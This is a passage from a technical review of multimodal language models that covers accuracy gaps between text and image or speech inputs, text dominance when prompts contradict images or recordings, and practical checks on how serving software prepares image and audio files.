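If a model can solve typed problems but skips the reasoning when it gets a picture, it can be trained on its own text answers. Sun and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B solve the GSM8K training problems as text and kept the solutions that ended in the right answer. They paired each solution with a picture of the problem and trained the model to produce that solution from the picture. They froze the encoder and trained only LoRA weights in the language core.

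Accuracy on pictures of GSM8K problems rose from 30.7% to 92.7%, and the gap between text and image accuracy shrank from 62.9 points to 1.4. Training only the encoder instead raised accuracy to 85.3%. So even when training the encoder fixes an error, the encoder may not have caused it. This is another reason for caution about the similar retraining results on the Turing Eye Test.

A smaller gap between text and picture accuracy is an improvement only if text accuracy does not fall. After training on MMLU questions, Qwen3-VL-8B's gap fell from 7.4 points to 0.5, mostly because the model got worse at text. Its accuracy with pictures rose only from 71.0% to 71.7%, so its accuracy with text must have dropped from 78.4% to about 72%. InternVL3-8B improved in both forms, from 59.8% to 74.0% with text and from 33.9% to 72.5% with pictures.

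### Text that a model recognizes but doesn't use

Shi (2026), in *VLMs Read Aloud*, tests the possibility that van Sprang and colleagues' check leaves open, namely that a model can transcribe words from a picture and still fail to use them in an answer. Shi took questions about long documents and made a picture of only the passages needed to answer each one. The model answered from the picture, from the original text and from its own transcript. Shi counted a passage as recognized if a second, separate transcript contained the right answer word for word, and defined the read–use gap on those questions as

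$$G = \text{accuracy from the transcript} - \text{accuracy from the picture}.$$

With letters 15 pixels tall, Qwen3-VL-8B recognized the evidence for 84% of the questions. It answered 66.4% of these correctly from its own transcript and 55.7% from the picture. Its wrong answers were mostly other names or facts from the same passage, not misspellings of the right one. For example, if a passage named both an author's birthplace and the city where she worked, the model might give the wrong city. These are utilization failures, like LLaVA's failure to name dog breeds it had encoded.

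Enlarging the letters to 24 pixels reduced the gap to 3.8 points but required 2.6 times as many image tokens. With larger language models, the gap stayed between 11 and 14 points, even though recognition rose from 62% in the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL to 88% in the 32-billion-parameter version.

Models that reason before answering had much smaller gaps or none, apparently because they copy the evidence into their reasoning. When Shi made two of them skip the reasoning, the gap went from −1.5 to 11.2 points in one and from 6.0 to 13.1 in the other. Transcripts that the models wrote before receiving the question restored most of the benefit. Shortened versions of their reasoning also helped if they stated the answer, but not if Shi removed every mention of it. Sun and colleagues instead attribute the gap to a lack of step-by-step calculation. Both explanations could be right, because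 a math problem requires calculation, while most of Shi's questions require finding a fact.

Shi's selection of questions may make the gap look somewhat larger than it is. If one transcript contains the exact answer, another by the same model probably does too, and the scoring requires that exact string. An answer from the picture that used a slightly different form of a name would count as wrong. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the gap nearly disappeared when the letters were larger.

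Shi tested GPT-6.1 and Gemini 4 on 90 questions and found a gap of 3.6 points for GPT-6.1 and none for Gemini 4. That gap is only about three answers, so it gives little reason to think that GPT-6.1 has the problem.

Shi's results help explain why transcribing first helps in some studies and hurts in others. It helps when the letters are large enough to recognize but too small for the model to use directly. On sharp scans, Qwen3-VL-8B had no gap for transcription to close. On questions about purely pictorial evidence, transcribing lowered its accuracy by 8.3 points, because a transcript leaves out what isn't text.

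### Pictures in place of words

*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaced individual words with pictures of what they mean, rather than turning a whole sentence into a picture of its text. In a question about drawing aces from a deck of cards, for example, pictures replace "aces" and "cards", and the rest stays as text. The researchers used Gemini 2.0 Flash to choose words in MMLU questions that a picture could show, had Gemini generate the pictures and filtered out unsuitable ones. This left 1,516 questions with an average of 4.6 pictures each.

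All 42 models tested did worse with the pictures. The gap ranged from 4.2 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 47.4 for InternVL2-8B and averaged 19.6. It averaged 10.1 points for reasoning models and 25.5 for the others. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step didn't reliably help. It widened the gap by about 3 points for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL and narrowed it by about as much for the 8-billion-parameter version. So the reasoning models' smaller gap probably comes from their training, though they may differ from the others in other ways too.

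Two controls show that most of the loss comes from working out what a picture stands for. Adding blank white images to the original questions changed accuracy by no more than a point, so longer input wasn't the cause. When Hua and colleagues replaced each word with a picture of the written word instead of a picture of the object, the loss was much smaller.

Sometimes the problem is an ambiguous picture rather than the model. A picture of an ace could also stand for "card", "spade" or "heart". When two people chose the intended word for each picture from four options, they were right for 92.0% and 89.2% of the pictures. If a person has an independent 0.9 probability of recognizing each picture, the chance of recognizing all of them in a question with 4.6 pictures is $0.9^{4.6} \approx 0.62$. The rest of the question would often make the meaning clear, but people might well also score several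 points lower with pictures than with text.

The size of the gap also depends on how the researchers selected the questions. They kept only questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash answered correctly both as text and with written descriptions in place of the pictures. When they filtered with GPT-5-mini instead, Gemini 3 Flash's gap rose from 4.2 to 7.7 points and Claude Opus 4.6's from 5.7 to 8.1. The ranking of the nine models in this comparison stayed the same, so the test is better for comparing models than for estimating how much accuracy a model loses.

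Hua and colleagues then used the same method to make about 117,000 user requests for training, with pictures replacing some of the words. They trained one copy of Qwen2-VL-7B on these requests and another on the same requests as plain text. The gap was 23.2 points without either kind of training, 26.8 after the text version and 16.7 after the picture version. Training on text therefore widened the gap, which is a risk for developers who add text to the later stages of training to protect language skills. In a smaller experiment with InternVL3-8B, the gap shrank because accuracy with pictures rose from 43.8% to 51.8%, while accuracy with text barely changed.

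### A task that is easier as a picture

Some tasks are easier as pictures than as text. *A failure of Imagination* describes a test in which models count rectangles and trapezoids. The model gets either the picture or the program that draws it, which is a shuffled list of lines with the coordinates of their endpoints. For a picture with one rectangle and one trapezoid, the list has eight lines, and the model has to work out which four lines form each shape and what angles they make.

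Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral were far more accurate when given the picture than when given the program. With the program, they did no better than the text-only models they were built from, with or without step-by-step reasoning. Training on images had evidently not taught their language components to construct a useful picture from a description.

The program and the picture determine the same answer, but the program takes more work to interpret, because a reader has to work out from the coordinates the geometry that the picture shows directly. A performance gap between two forms therefore partly reflects this difference in work. It is a fair measure of the input channel only when both forms require about the same work, as a typed sentence and a clear picture of that sentence do.

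*A failure of Imagination* applies the reverse of Sun and colleagues' remedy. It trains the model, given only the program, to reproduce the internal vectors it computes when it has the picture. The training included no counting questions, but it substantially improved the model's counting from programs, even for drawings more complex than those in the training data.

### Typed and spoken questions

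*Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (Cuervo, Seto and colleagues, 2025) defines a broader measure for speech, the text–speech understanding gap. This is the difference between the original text model's performance on typed questions and the speech model's performance on spoken ones. Suppose the original model gets 80% of typed questions right, and the speech model built from it gets 77% of typed questions and 68% of spoken ones right. The gap is 12 percentage points. Three of these come from forgetting, because speech training damaged the model's text ability, and nine come from the model treating the same words differently when they are spoken.

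Cuervo and colleagues measure the second part, which they call cross-modal misalignment, by comparing next-token probabilities after text $w$ and after the same content with some of it spoken, $c$:

$$M = \sum D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\text{next token} \mid w)\,\|\,P(\text{next token} \mid c)\big)$$

Cuervo and colleagues measure forgetting by comparing the original model with the speech model on identical text, using $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the same measure of difference that Zhang used for blurred pictures. They trained many speech versions of Qwen2.5-3B and found that misalignment alone accounted for about 75% of the variation in speech scores, and that forgetting explained little of the rest.

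When the models learned to predict the next word from audiobooks and online conversations, misalignment grew with the amount of data, probably because these recordings cover far fewer subjects than the text a language model learns from. Distillation worked better. It trains the speech model to produce the same probabilities from the spoken version of a passage as the original model produces from the written version. The researchers also added synthetic speech on subjects that the recordings rarely covered. With less than a tenth of the speech data, the resulting models of 3 and 7 billion parameters came close to the strongest open model in the comparison.

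*Understanding the Modality Gap* (2025) tracks the gap between a speech model's scores on typed and spoken questions during training. After 2,000 steps, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 52.9% on typed questions and 35.3% on spoken ones, a gap of 17.6 points. After 10,000 steps, it scored 54.9% and 45.6%, a gap of 9.3 points. Most of the reduction came between steps 2,000 and 4,000.

The gap also depends heavily on the task. Hsu and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Omni scored 73.5% on knowledge questions as text and 70.2% as speech, but 72.7% on reasoning tasks as text and 59.9% as speech. Most of the difference on the reasoning tasks came from puzzles about a chain of people, each of whom says whether the next lies or tells the truth. The model solved 89.6% of these as text and 52.0% as speech, which is about the rate expected from guessing between two answers. On navigation problems,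 it scored 58.0% in both formats. A cascade did better than direct speech input on the reasoning tasks and worse on the knowledge questions.

One possible explanation is that speech and text have different internal vectors. For images, Van Sprang and colleagues found that open models were more consistent when their vectors for a word and for a picture of it were more alike. Similar vectors may not be enough, though. Hsu and colleagues found that the vectors for spoken and typed questions were much alike in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Omni, but in the last layers the model still favored the right answer to different degrees. When they adjusted the speech vectors at the input to have the same average and spread as text vectors, accuracy on the reasoning tasks fell from 62.3% to 46.8%. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) reviews other remedies, most of which train a model to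 give the same output for speech as for text, without requiring its internal vectors to match.

Voice products can lose accuracy in other ways. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025) compared systems on the same tasks by text and by voice and found a gap even when a voice interface passed the questions to a text model, GPT-5. The cause in that case may be the transcription, the spoken output or the limited time for reasoning in a live conversation. The gap can be very small on an easy task. For example, Gemini 3 Flash scored nearly the same by text and by voice on finding answers in a passage.

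People also speak differently from how they write, and this can reduce accuracy even when the model receives only text. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) rewrote typed questions to resemble transcripts of speech and, separately, added typing errors. Accuracy fell by 9.7 points with the speech-like wording and by 3.0 points with the typing errors. The difference appeared only on tasks that required reasoning, and loose sentence structure mattered more than fillers such as "um". Tests that use written questions read aloud word for word leave out this loss, so they may underestimate how much accuracy drops when people speak freely.

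## When the image or recording contradicts the text

The text in a prompt sometimes disagrees with the picture or recording that comes with it. If a user uploads a photograph of a red car and asks why "this blue car" is parked on the sidewalk, a model that discusses a blue car has followed the text. Text dominance is the tendency to follow text when it contradicts an image or a recording. Researchers use the term, or related ones, for three different conflicts:

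- The prompt contradicts the input. For example, a recording contains a barking dog, but a description in the prompt mentions a meowing cat.
- Text inside an image contradicts the scene. For example, a photograph shows a jar of salt with the label "sugar". These words reach the model through the image channel, so the typed prompt may be completely neutral.
- General knowledge contradicts an unusual image. For example, a picture shows a chicken with three legs and the model answers "two". Nothing in the input is false, and the wrong answer presumably comes from the language prior.

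A wrong answer alone doesn't show that the text caused it. If a model given a recording of a barking dog and a description of a cat answers "cat", it may have followed the description, or it may mistake this bark for a meow even without the description. A test therefore has to run the recording alone. It also has to run the description alone, because a model that misunderstands the description will look as if it had resisted it. An item is good evidence of text dominance only if the model answers correctly from the recording alone and gives the same false answer from the description alone and from both together.

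### False descriptions of recordings

*When Audio and Text Disagree* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) introduces MCR-BENCH, a test of conflicts between audio and text. Its 3,000 items cover three tasks: answering questions about everyday sounds, recognizing vocal sounds such as laughs, and naming the emotion in lines from the television series *Friends*. Models answer first from the recording alone, then with a text description that is true, false or irrelevant. For example, if the question is "Are people speaking?" and the correct answer is yes, the false description is "There are no people speaking." The prompt includes a warning that the description may be accurate, inaccurate or irrelevant.

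The table gives each model's accuracy from the recording alone, followed by its accuracy with a false description.

| Model | Everyday sounds | Vocal sounds | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio-Chat | 87.8%, 1.7% | 60.1%, 3.0% | 24.5%, 0.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 87.5%, 1.5% | 85.4%, 11.8% | 41.8%, 0.0% |
| SALMONN-7B | 62.2%, 1.7% | 60.5%, 25.1% | 25.1%, 0.1% |
| SALMONN-13B | 70.0%, 2.7% | 48.8%, 24.4% | 46.9%, 0.0% |
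| Gazelle | 60.5%, 3.5% | 18.2%, 0.0% | 44.9%, 0.0% |
| Audio Flamingo 2 | 68.0%, 35.3% | 30.0%, 1.3% | 30.8%, 15.9% |
| SeaLLMs-Audio-7B | 72.8%, 1.3% | 65.2%, 7.1% | 49.9%, 0.1% |

Wang and colleagues summarize the effect with the text influence rate. For false descriptions, the published rates match this calculation:

$$\mathrm{TIR} = \frac{\text{answers that change from right to wrong}}{\text{answers that were right from the recording alone}}$$

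Out of 1,000 questions about everyday sounds, Qwen-Audio-Chat would answer 878 correctly from the recording alone. With false descriptions, about 863 of those correct answers become wrong, a rate of 863/878 = 98.3%. The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of all questions, which would give 86.3% in this example and, in general, lower rates than the paper reports.

Most of these models got almost none of the yes-or-no questions right. Confusion alone can't explain this, because a model that was guessing would get about half right. Adding an irrelevant description did much less damage. Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on everyday sounds fell from 87.5% to 75.5%, and SALMONN-7B's rose from 62.2% to 73.8%.

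The emotion scores are weaker evidence because Qwen-Audio-Chat named the right emotion in only a quarter of the recordings when it had no description. For most recordings, then, the model had no correct answer for the text to override.

Wang and colleagues measured the confidence of Qwen2-Audio and SeaLLMs-Audio by the probability of the most likely token. Confidence was about as high with false descriptions as with true ones, and sometimes higher. A program that sends only low-confidence answers to a person for review would therefore miss most of these errors.

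Two classifiers trained on Qwen2-Audio's internal vectors could tell whether a text description of a recording was true or false. At the last layer, the better one was right 98% of the time. Wang and colleagues infer that the model internally detects the contradiction but doesn't act on it. The classifiers may instead have learned the wording of the false descriptions, since GPT-4o wrote them as contradictions and such sentences often contain "no" or "not". Running the classifiers on the same descriptions without the recordings would show whether they depend on the sound at all.

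Warnings in the prompt helped little. The most effective one, a statement that the model tends to trust text more than audio, raised Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on everyday sounds with false descriptions from 1.5% to either 6.9% or 17.4% (the paper gives both figures). Training on 1,000 mismatched examples from the everyday-sound and emotion tasks raised that accuracy to 42.1%. On vocal sounds, which the training left out, accuracy rose only from 11.8% to 17.7%. The training also made the model worse at using true descriptions. With a true description of the emotion, its accuracy fell from 100% to 60.6%.

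All seven models are open ones from 2025 or earlier, and Wang and colleagues tested no commercial system.

### Questions about objects that aren't there

Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, test a less obvious kind of false text, a question that assumes something untrue. In one picture from their benchmark, HalluScope, a batter is holding a bat but no cap is visible. Three control questions ask separately whether the picture contains a bat, a statue and a cap. A fourth asks which logo appears on the batter's cap, and the right response is that there is no cap.

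The researchers chose absent objects that would fit the scene by measuring how often objects appear together. The pointwise mutual information of objects $a$ and $b$ is

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

If chairs appear in 10% of pictures and tables in 12%, they would appear together in 1.2% by chance. If they appear together in 6%, the ratio is 5 and the pointwise mutual information (PMI) is $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$. For each candidate object that isn't visible in a picture, software adds up its PMI with every object that is, then picks the candidate with the highest sum.

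| Model | Present object | Unrelated absent object | Expected absent object | Rejects the false premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6% | 94.1% | 64.9% | 41.6% |
| Molmo-7B | 97.5% | 85.6% | 61.2% | 29.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5% | 97.9% | 86.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0% | 97.2% | 81.5% | 64.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8% | 91.1% | 54.6% | 6.3% |

These figures come from 3,000 pictures with object names from COCO, and a second set gave similar results. Khayatan and colleagues compare the last column with the first two and conclude that the text of the instruction misleads models more than poor vision does. Comparing the last column with the third is fairer because both concern the same object. The clearest cases of text dominance in the benchmark are pictures where a model denied the object when asked directly but went along with it when the question assumed it. LLaVA-1.5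 correctly denied the expected object in 54.6% of pictures but rejected the false premise in only 6.3%, so it did this in at least 48.3% of pictures. Qwen2.5-VL did so in at least 16.7%.

Vision errors may explain part of the drop from the second column to the third, because an expected object often resembles something that is in the picture. In the baseball example, the object detector that helped build the benchmark also reported a cap at first, and a later check removed it. Software also made the final decision about which objects are absent, so some labels are probably wrong.

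Text-only models also accept false premises. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reviews studies that connect such errors with anchoring, an excessive reliance on information in the prompt, and sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user's assumptions. Replacing each picture with an accurate list of its objects, as Jing and colleagues did for POPE, would show how much of the problem is unrelated to vision. If a model still names a logo on a cap when the list contains no cap, the error does not come from the image input.

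### Familiar objects with one detail changed

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) kept the prompt neutral and changed the picture. They added a leg to animals, a stripe to the Adidas logo, or a row to a chessboard, and people checked the pictures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

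| Pictures | Average of the five models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Altered car and shoe logos | 6.1% | 9.3% |
| Flags with a star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% | 14.6% |
| Chess and xiangqi boards with a piece removed or replaced | 26.3% | 44.1% |
| Game boards with a row or column added or removed | 2.3% | 4.8% |
| Optical illusions, original and altered | 50.9% | 54.3% |
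| Grids with one cell that breaks the pattern | 22.4% | 34.5% |

The models' average accuracy across the seven groups was 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers were the familiar ones, such as saying that a puma shown with five legs has four. On the illusions, where each question has two possible answers, the models were right on 78.0% of the originals and 23.7% of the altered versions. The two figures add up to about 100%, as they would for a model that gives the same answer to both versions.

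All five models scored 100% on unaltered pictures, but this control doesn't show that they can count, because a model can answer "four" for an ordinary puma without using the legs in the picture. In the same study, a linear probe on image encoders identified the number of legs with 95.3% accuracy, which suggests that the encoders capture the leg count but the models fail to use it. But that probe can't have covered the five commercial models.

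Removing the background, which weakens the cue to the familiar object, raised average accuracy to 38.1% and cut the share of familiar answers to 35.1%. Roughly a quarter of the answers were now wrong in some other way, so poor counting also contributes to the errors. This is especially likely for the game boards, since models also miscounted plain grids in BlindTest.

Vo and colleagues designed the patterned grids for this test, so no model can have learned the expected count from text. Models still tended to give the number that fit the pattern in the surrounding cells. Part of the effect therefore comes from regularities within the picture, and the term "text dominance" is too narrow to describe it.

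When Vo and colleagues also wrote the subject's name, such as "Adidas", on the altered pictures, accuracy fell by another 2 to 6 points. This is only indirect evidence about labels that contradict a scene, because "Adidas" strengthens the association with the familiar logo without stating a number of stripes.

Simple remedies helped only slightly. Telling the models to double-check their answers or rely only on the image raised scores by about 2 points on average, according to a summary from KAIST, the Korean university where some of the researchers work. With image tools, o4-mini improved from 23.2% to 25.1%, but it used the tools on only 30% of the questions. Models trained specifically to count, such as Molmo-72B and the much smaller Moondream-2B, averaged 36%.

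Newer models can do far better. In October 2026, AnotherWrapper, a website that compares models' prices and test scores, listed three results on this benchmark, all for ByteDance models: 83.6% for Seed 2.1 Pro, 68.3% for Seed 2.1 Turbo and 58.4% for Seed 2.0 Mini. The site doesn't make clear who ran the tests or whether the conditions match the original ones, and the pictures have been public since 2025, so a developer could have trained on similar ones. It lists no scores for current GPT, Gemini or Claude models. Vo and colleagues say GPT-5 and Grok 4, both from 2025, perform about as poorly as the five models in the table. The old average of 17% is no longer a limit for the whole field, but these scores don't show how much other developers' models have improved.

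### Text and audio inside a speech model

In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of text dominance inside Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox. They started with sentence pairs from Billa's benchmark that differ in one detail, such as whether a man "has been married" two or three times. The model gets one version as text and the other as synthetic speech, then chooses between the two answers. Each version appears equally often as text and as speech, so a model with no bias toward either format would follow the audio half the time.

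Qwen2-Audio followed the text in about 70% of cases when the text came after the recording, but in only 47% to 50% when it came first. Ultravox followed the text in 56% to 66% of cases in either order. In MCR-BENCH, Qwen2-Audio had followed nearly every false description of everyday sounds, so the strength of text dominance depends on the task as well as the model. One likely reason for the difference is that Cho and colleagues use spoken sentences, which the core can compare with the text word for word.

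The researchers then looked for the attention heads and neurons that matter most for each channel. They estimated how much the answer would change if each component's output came from a run with the opposite fact. They ranked the components by this effect and kept the smallest top group that preserved at least 80% of the model's preference for the right answer, which they call a circuit. These circuits contained 20% of the components in Qwen2-Audio and 10% in Ultravox. Finally, they gave the model conflicting inputs and replaced a circuit's output with its average value, which removes the specific information. The table shows how often the models followed the audio, averaged over the four kinds of changed detail.

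| Model | Nothing removed | Text circuit removed | Audio circuit removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 39% | 78% | 22% | 49% |
| Ultravox | 28% | 90% | 3% | 40% |

Evidence from the audio must have reached the language core, because the models could use it once the competing text was gone. Cho and colleagues go further and conclude that the text circuit "actively suppresses" the audio. The experiment doesn't establish this, because removing one of two competing sources would let the remaining one decide the answer even if neither had suppressed the other. Removing the audio circuit had the opposite effect, but that doesn't show that audio suppresses text. A simpler explanation is that both kinds of evidence reach the final decision and text carries more weight there.

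Deleting a circuit isn't a practical remedy, since it would also damage the model's use of ordinary text. Cho and colleagues instead tried back-patching, a method from earlier work on language models. The model first processes the whole input while software saves the vectors of the audio tokens at a late layer. In a second run, these vectors replace the ones at an early layer:

$$h^{(\text{early})}[\text{audio}] \leftarrow h^{(\text{late})}[\text{audio}]$$

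For example, vectors from layer 31 may go into layer 2. Audio and text vectors become more similar in later layers, so the model's layers then process audio information that already resembles text more closely.

Across eight languages, back-patching raised the share of answers that followed the audio from 30% to 46% in Qwen2-Audio and from 41% to 48% in Ultravox. When text and audio agreed, Qwen2-Audio's accuracy stayed at about 92%. With natural voices, the gains were smaller, at 13 points for Qwen2-Audio and 2 for Ultravox. The researchers had also chosen the best layers separately for each language and type of conflict. With one fixed pair of layers, Qwen2-Audio's average gain was only 6 points, and in English it followed the audio 4 points less often than without back-patching.

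Back-patching also seems simply to give audio more weight, regardless of which input is right, so it helps only when the audio is more reliable than the text. SALMONN already followed the audio about half the time, and back-patching raised that to 58%. A method that restored balance between the two inputs would have left that rate unchanged.

### Attention heads that respond to audio

Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya (2026), in *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?*, strengthened audio in a different way. For each attention head in the language core, they measured what share of the last prompt token's attention goes to the audio tokens. They then selected the 20 heads, out of 1,024, whose share correlated most strongly, positively or negatively, with right answers on a set of practice questions. They call these audio-specialist heads, though the name is somewhat loose because the selection also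 allows heads that attend more to audio when the model is wrong.

These heads determine which layers the intervention uses. The model processes each question twice, once with the recording and once with silence of the same length. The difference between the two internal vectors, $h_\ell^{\text{audio}} - h_\ell^{\text{silence}}$, represents what the recording changed at layer $\ell$. Software averages the differences, giving more weight to layers with more of the selected heads, and adds a multiple of the result to the model's final vector:

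$$h^* = h_{\text{final}} + \beta \sum_\ell w_\ell \left(h_\ell^{\text{audio}} - h_\ell^{\text{silence}}\right)$$

If 5 of the 20 heads are in layer 22, that layer's weight $w_\ell$ is 0.25. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength.

On MMAU, a multiple-choice test on speech, music and other sounds, this steering raised Qwen2-Audio's accuracy from 49.2% to 57.3%. R1-AQA, a relative of Qwen2-Audio with additional training in answering questions about audio, improved from 64.5% to 69.4%. When the researchers followed the same procedure with randomly chosen heads, each model gained about 2 points, so the choice of heads matters, but some of the improvement comes from the steering itself. Accuracy fell when $\beta$ was too large. The extra run with silence roughly doubles the computation.

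MMAU contains no deliberately false text, so these gains show better use of audio but not whether steering helps a model resist a false description. There is reason for doubt, because a related method for images helped only slightly in a test with false premises. The method compares the model's output for the original picture with its output for a noisy copy and strengthens the difference. When Khayatan and colleagues tried it on HalluScope, the share of false premises rejected rose from 5.9% to 7.7% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 58.0% to 58.4% for Qwen2-VL.

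### Which channel deserves trust

MCR-BENCH counts an answer as right only if it agrees with the recording. Outside a benchmark, the text may be the better source. A user who was in the room knows whether a faint noise on the recording was a cough or a laugh. The label on a jar is usually better evidence of its contents than the look of the white crystals inside. If a cap would cover only a few pixels after the software shrinks the photograph, a model's failure to detect one is weak evidence that there is none.

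A simple calculation shows when following the text is reasonable. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model interprets recordings correctly with probability $r_A$, the text is right with probability $r_T$, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the probability that the recording's answer is right is

$$\frac{r_A(1-r_T)}{r_A(1-r_T) + r_T(1-r_A)}.$$

Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on everyday sounds is $r_A = 0.875$. If text descriptions are right 95% of the time, the model's interpretation of the audio is right in only 27% of disagreements, so it should follow the text. That share rises to 87.5% if the descriptions are right only half the time. For emotions, which Qwen2-Audio identifies correctly in only 42% of recordings, it should follow almost any careful description.

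A benchmark that always scores the answer matching the recording or picture as correct measures a preference as well as a fault. People rarely attach false descriptions to their own files, so it is reasonable for a model trained mostly on true descriptions to rely on them. The fault is relying on them equally in all circumstances. In MCR-BENCH, the prompt included a warning that descriptions might be false, but models that were usually right from the recording alone still followed them almost every time. The results for altered animals show an even clearer fault. An apparent fifth leg in an ordinary photograph may well be a tail, so some reluctance to count it is sensible, but the question was about the animal in the picture, and models still missed the extra leg in 98% of cases.

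A model can also report the conflict, for example by answering, "The description says nobody is speaking, but the recording seems to contain two voices." This lets the user decide, and it is often the most useful response when the model can't tell which source is better. Most of these tests give no separate credit for reporting the conflict. MCR-BENCH scores agreement with the recording, Vo and colleagues require a number, and Cho and colleagues allow only two answers. HalluScope comes closest, because a language model judges whether each response rejects the false premise. But HalluScope always counts the picture as correct, so its premise questions don't test whether a model can recognize when the user is right instead.

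Khayatan and colleagues trained models to reject false premises, and their results show what this can cost. They used pairs of responses to the same question, one that fits the picture and one that invents something, and trained the models to prefer the first. LLaVA-1.5 then rejected 84.7% of HalluScope's false premises, up from 5.9%. On CP-Bench, a test that also includes questions with true premises, the trained models did worse on those:

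| Model | False premises, before and after | True premises, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.5%, 73.5% | 100%, 72.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 19.2%, 75.0% | 88.0%, 69.6% |

The models did get better at telling true premises from false ones, since the gains are much larger than the losses. But if both kinds of error are equally bad, the training helps users only when more than about 27% of the questions to LLaVA-1.5, or 25% for Qwen2-VL, rest on a false premise. If only 5% do, the training lowers LLaVA-1.5's overall accuracy from 95% to about 72%.

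## How to test one input channel at a time

Training models to reject false premises made them worse at answering questions with true premises, so one score can rise while a channel becomes less reliable for ordinary users. A tester therefore needs several comparisons, each of which changes only one part of the request. The table lists eight tests in a sensible order, starting with file checks because a fault there would spoil every later result. For example, if the software shrinks every scan to a thumbnail, the tester can't judge the encoder from a low score.

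| Test | What it can show | What it can't show | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the file arrives intact | Rotation, shrinking, a wrong sampling rate or missing tokens | Whether the model uses what arrives | The serving software, or a test file for a closed model |
| Remove the input | How many questions the wording alone can answer, and whether the model admits that the file is missing | Whether the model ignores a file it does receive | Ordinary requests |
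| Swap in an unrelated input | Which answers don't depend on the file's content | Which part of the content matters | Ordinary requests |
| Weaken only the relevant evidence | Whether the answer depends on that part | Whether an unchanged answer came from the surroundings or from a guess | Editing tools; token probabilities help |
| Degrade the whole input in steps | How fast accuracy falls, and from what point | Which part of the system fails first | Ordinary requests |
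| Present the same content as text | How much accuracy the channel costs | Whether the model misread the content or misused it | Ordinary requests and an exact text version |
| Introduce a conflict | Which source the model follows | Which source it should follow | Ordinary requests |
| Probe internal vectors | Whether the evidence is present | Whether the answer depends on it | Open weights |

### Checking that the file arrives intact

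Serving software receives a request, prepares the image or audio file and runs the model. Two companies can serve the same weights with different software, and a fault in how the software prepares the file looks like a fault in the model.

vLLM, a widely used open serving program, has had several. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3406* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists three image faults in versions 0.11.0 to 0.23.0. Phones often store a photograph unrotated and add a note about which way is up. vLLM ignored that note, so a receipt that looked upright on the user's screen could reach the model sideways. It also mishandled transparency in some PNG files, which could make nearly invisible elements solid, and it loaded only the first frame of an animated picture. Developers have since merged a fix.

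Sound has similar problems. NVD's *CVE-2026-34760*, from the United States government's vulnerability database, concerns how vLLM combined several audio channels into one before version 0.18.0. It took a plain average, while the international standard gives the channels different weights. Film dialogue usually comes from the center channel, so the model could receive it more quietly than a listener hears it. vLLM's *Wrong timestamps if audio > 30s* (2026), a user's report from January, describes a different error. The software cuts long recordings at quiet moments, which can be up to a second before the planned cut, but it doesn't correct the time stamps. They drift by about half a second per segment, or five seconds after ten segments, so every answer about when something was said can be wrong even if the transcript is perfect.

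A wrong sampling rate does more damage. If software passes a recording with 48,000 samples per second to an encoder designed for 16,000, one second of speech is stretched to three and every pitch drops to a third. Software can't detect the mistake from the sample values alone, so Hugging Face's audio software prints a warning when a developer leaves out the rate. According to the warning, which a user quotes in *Set sampling_rate in wav2vec 2.0 processor*, a forum thread about a speech encoder, the omission can cause "silent errors that might be hard to debug".

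Some loss of image detail is deliberate. The llama.cpp change *fix Pixtral OOM with large images by capping image_size to 1024* limits images to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels for models with the Pixtral encoder, because larger ones used up the graphics processor's memory. On a scanned page 3,300 pixels tall, letters 30 pixels tall would shrink to about 9. Baseten, a company that hosts models, lets customers set the resolution to low, high, original or automatic. A tester who leaves it on automatic may unknowingly compare two models at different resolutions.

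An image can also need more tokens than the input limit allows. In *Using truncation in idefics3 processor*, Hugging Face user jainarchit76 limited the input to 512 tokens, which left 485 places for 2,197 image vectors. The software stopped with an error, which is much better than silently keeping 22% of the vectors and letting the model answer from them.

The format of the message matters too. According to Kimi's documentation for image requests, developers should send the content as a structured list and not convert it to a string. If they convert it, the picture might reach the language model as thousands of meaningless characters. In the forum thread *Using InternVL3 to perform OCR tasks yields worse results in vLLM*, a user found that the model read text much worse in vLLM than in LMDeploy, another serving program. Someone replied that an earlier case was caused by a wrong chat template,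 the pattern that marks where each part of a conversation begins. That template had since been corrected, so the cause of the new case was still unknown.

With access to the software, a tester can inspect the prepared image, play the prepared audio, and count the tokens. LLaVA-1.5 should receive 576 image tokens, and a Whisper encoder should produce 1,500 vectors for 30 seconds of audio. For a closed model, the tester can check some of this with a test card, such as an image with a different two-letter code in each corner, an arrow pointing up, and a line of digits at each of five sizes. If the model swaps the left and right codes or can read only the largest digits, the tester knows before running any benchmark that something is wrong, but not whether the cause is bad preparation or a weak encoder. For audio, the tester can use a recording with one spoken code word near the start and another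 near the end.

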